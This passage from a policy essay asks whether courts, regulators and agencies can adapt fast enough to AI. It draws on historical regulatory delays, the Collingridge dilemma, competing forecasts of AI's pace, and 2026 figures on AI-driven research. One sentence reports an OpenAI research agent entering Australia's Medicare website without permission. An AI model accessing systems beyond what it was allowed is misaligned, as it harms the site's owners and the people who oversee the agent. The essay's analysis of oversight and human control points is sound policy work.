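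| Mistaken takedown notices | 2013 or earlier | None that protects most users | At least 13 so far |
| Fake comments to the FCC | 2017 | None in general use | 9 so far |
| Break-ins by AI agents | 2026 | Australian standards, still only planned | Less than 1 so far |

The fastest repairs came from agencies that already had power over a few companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had temporary price limits running about a month after the Flash Crash, and neither it nor the FCC had to wait for a new statute. The slowest repairs depended on thousands of independent organisations changing their equipment or habits. Accountants had recommended a depository for Wall Street 31 years before the crisis, so counting only the five years it took understates the delay.

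The table doesn't measure how often institutions fail, because it includes only cases in which something went wrong. An institution that hired enough people in time, or bought better software before its backlog grew, would not appear in it. Nobody has shown that institutions always fail under pressure, though a reader who looked only at these ten rows might conclude that they do.

Other biases make repairs look faster than they are. Four of the cases have no finished repair, so the average covers only the other six and may leave out some of the longest waits. Some failures never get a starting date because the victims don't know about them or don't complain.

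Choosing the dates also involves judgment. Counting from the Flash Crash to the first temporary pauses would give one month instead of three years. The number of years is also a poor measure of harm, since ten years without a complete record of share orders probably hurt fewer people than a few days of a bank run would.

### Regulating too early and too late

Writing rules accounts for only part of these delays, but it is the part that lawyers have studied most. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on this pacing problem. In it, Marchant, a law professor, argues that the gap between technology and law is widening because computing power and the ability to read DNA have grown exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower.

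In one of Marchant's examples, on air pollution, Congress tied certain legal requirements to the ozone standard of the time and made no allowance for a new one. When the standard changed, applying the old requirements as written would have been absurd. Congress could have foreseen this problem without predicting any invention, because the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically.

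Marchant's remedies include faster rule-making, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, compulsory reviews, specialised courts, and general principles in place of detailed rules. Defenders of existing rules would welcome the general principles. Expiry dates would suit rules such as price bands, whose percentages occasionally need adjusting. But neither remedy would give an overloaded office more capacity.

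In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland argues against ignoring a technology until it is nearly ready for use. Waiting might save regulators some of this work, but he argues that lawyers would then have more to learn in less time, and the technology might already be so tied up with other systems that it would be hard to change.

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in 1980. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this is partly because the technology has by then gained supporters with an interest in keeping it as it is.

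Email's designers let anyone send a message under any name, which did little harm while a few thousand researchers used it. By the time the Federal Trade Commission recommended authentication in 2004, businesses worldwide relied on the original design. Share trading adapted more easily because exchanges could change their software without requiring investors to change anything.

Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite Collingridge's dilemma often neglect his remedies. He doubted that better prediction would solve it. He advised keeping several options open, preferring choices that are easy to reverse, and building many small units instead of a few huge ones, so that a mistake in one is easier to correct. By that standard, a delay or a cap is a good early measure, since an official can change its length or level later. A duty on a chokepoint may be harder to undo once companies have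 organised their business around it.

The EU's AI Act shows that a law can be both late and premature. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* notes that the Act took more than three years to pass while the technology kept advancing, and that it will be hard to amend. The Centre also worries that the EU acted too soon and may have committed its institutions to a course that won't fit the way AI develops.

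Delegation is one way to act faster with less guesswork. In *The 30-Day problem*, Lorna Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, suggests that legislators set broad limits and let expert bodies make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit. The SEC's quick response in 2010 counts in favour of this approach. But an expert body still has to know what is going wrong, and investigators needed 147 days to explain the Flash Crash.

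### The case that there will be time

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades. They distinguish four stages: the invention of new AI methods, the innovation that turns a method into a product, the adoption of the product by a person or firm, and its diffusion through society. Invention can be very fast, but they think the later stages set the pace of both benefits and harms.

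Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The gains came after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers, which took much trial and error.

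Narayanan and Kapoor see similar signs in AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Organisations move even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of development because it was unsafe to let them learn from crashes.

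If they are right, regulators can usually deal with each new use as it appears. They cite the circuit breakers introduced after the Flash Crash as an example. Acting too early would cause its own problems. Strict limits designed for a superintelligent AI could concentrate the technology in a few companies, which they consider a serious danger in itself. Such limits would also restrict people's freedom on the basis of forecasts that reasonable people reject. This argument goes further than Dickinson's case for restraint, which is mostly about the people who write the rules.

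They support some new rules. They want governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage when something goes wrong, and they support reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. These measures would help whether AI develops slowly or quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that speed is irrelevant in most areas of human work, and that people are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be. A later debating experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues weakens this argument, because AI beat elite debaters until the researchers slowed it to a human pace. However, Narayanan and Kapoor's formal prediction was only about persuading people to act against their own interests, and they had already objected that getting people to give a small bonus to charity is a weak test of that.

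### The case that there may not be

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Once AI systems can do research as well as people, developers can run more of them and improve them far faster than universities can train scientists. The systems would speed up AI research first, then other technology, and eventually industry.

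Faster change would be a problem for governments because elections, court cases and international negotiations would still take about as long as they do now. At ten times the usual pace, the three years the EU spent on the AI Act would contain as much change as the three decades between Canter and Siegel's spam and Google's authentication rules. In that time, governments might have to deal with new weapons, small groups using AI to seize power, and AI systems that may deserve rights.

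Governments could ask AI to help them adapt, and MacAskill and Moorhouse consider when it would be reasonable to leave a problem to more capable future systems. They argue that some problems can't wait, because a danger may appear before such systems exist, or the chance to prevent it may pass early. Early decisions also set precedents, and some measures, such as recruiting and training staff for a new regulator, take years to have any effect.

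Their argument depends on fast research leading to fast change in the world, and Narayanan and Kapoor's examples give good reason to doubt that it always will. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however quickly someone designs the drug. But software can spread in a day, and several of the failures in the table involved only software.

### Invention and adoption in late 2026

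Recent measurements support MacAskill and Moorhouse on the speed of invention. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into a single index, and its September 2026 analysis found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of that trend, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11.

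In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR used OpenAI's records of how accurately the company's base models predict unseen text. Prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

AI also does more of the research itself. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected AI research to be automated gradually, but the six-month rise in Anthropic's estimates does not seem gradual.

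However, if AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would take 74 percent as long, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90 percent of the work instantly or help people do their share much more quickly. OpenAI's agents also performed unevenly, succeeding at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The slowest remaining tasks may hold up the rest of the work for a while.

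Adoption is more varied, and driverless cars still fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, a small number for a country the size of the United States. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. A regulator that issues permits can stop a dangerous use without first proving anything in court.

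Other organisations adopt AI as fast as they can. Enow describes a Pentagon directive from January 2026 that requires the armed forces to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their argument. Companies that build AI adopt it almost as soon as they invent it, because their own researchers are the first users. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) takes its figure from Anthropic's securities filing.

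Average adoption, such as the share of working hours spent using AI, matters a great deal for employment and economic growth but much less for whether institutions are overwhelmed, because a few users can be enough to overwhelm one. One student apparently sent the FCC millions of comments, and one company sent Google more than half of a year's takedown requests. Slower adoption by everyone else, even over 40 years, would have made no difference to either institution.

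Slow diffusion can even make things worse, because public institutions are among the slow adopters. If a court takes ten years to buy new software and learn to use it, while a firm that files lawsuits takes ten weeks, the court has to handle the firm's filings with its old procedures for nearly ten years.

Some harms also occur before a product reaches customers. An agent that OpenAI was using for its own internal research entered Australia's Medicare website without permission, although Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. Australia's decision to rely on existing laws lasted about eleven months, much less than diffusion over decades would suggest.

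Institutions probably have time to adapt to shifts that depend on millions of people changing how they work. They may have much less time to adapt to harms that one user or one developer can cause, which are the kind they have most often failed to handle in the past.

### When both sides automate

Institutions can use AI too. If AI brings a fraud office 100 times as many complaints but also lets each investigator handle 100 times as many, the office needs no more staff. Mail providers have kept most spam out of people's inboxes in a similar way.

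The work that still needs a person is harder to reduce. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* contrasts the tiny cost of producing one more automated decision with the cost of answering for it, which usually means looking at that particular case. Suppose a benefits agency makes 10,000 decisions a month and people contest 2 percent of them, so it holds 200 hearings. With AI, the agency rechecks everyone's eligibility continually and makes a million decisions a month. Even if better decisions halve the share that people contest, the agency has to hold 10,000 hearings. The number would stay at 200 only if people contested just one decision in 5,000.

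The essay offers a test for organisations to apply before installing an AI system. If the system's use grew a hundredfold, who would review the additional decisions, who could stop the system, and who would answer to the people it affected? If nobody can say, the organisation has planned its safeguards for a smaller system than the one it is about to run.

An institution's opponents will also adapt. Suppose an automated checker wrongly accepts one bad application in 1,000. A program that submits 1,000 different versions of a bad application has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, provided the checker's mistakes are independent. Limiting each person to six applications would cut that chance to 0.6 percent, which is a good reason to combine automatic checking with a cap. The cap helps less if people can privately test drafts on the same checker, as academic authors can with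 AI reviewers.

Defenders have advantages too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders can examine the inside of their own systems and protect them in several layers. A software maker can also use AI to look for flaws before a product goes on sale, while an attacker has to wait for its release. But these defenses cost money, and although OpenAI could afford to have AI search its agents' records, a town council or a volunteer software project could not pay for a search on that scale.

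When both sides act within milliseconds, people can take part only by deciding beforehand what the machines may do and when they must stop. Narayanan and Kapoor note that engineers already do this with nuclear reactors, where narrow automatic tools handle the fast reactions and people control the system as a whole. The Stanford essay similarly recommends building in points at which an AI agent must pause for a person's decision.

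This gives people back some control, but it requires them to foresee what could go wrong, which Collingridge thought was hard to do early on. A badly chosen limit also applies everywhere at once. In August 2015, for example, the price bands paused trading in hundreds of securities in one day.
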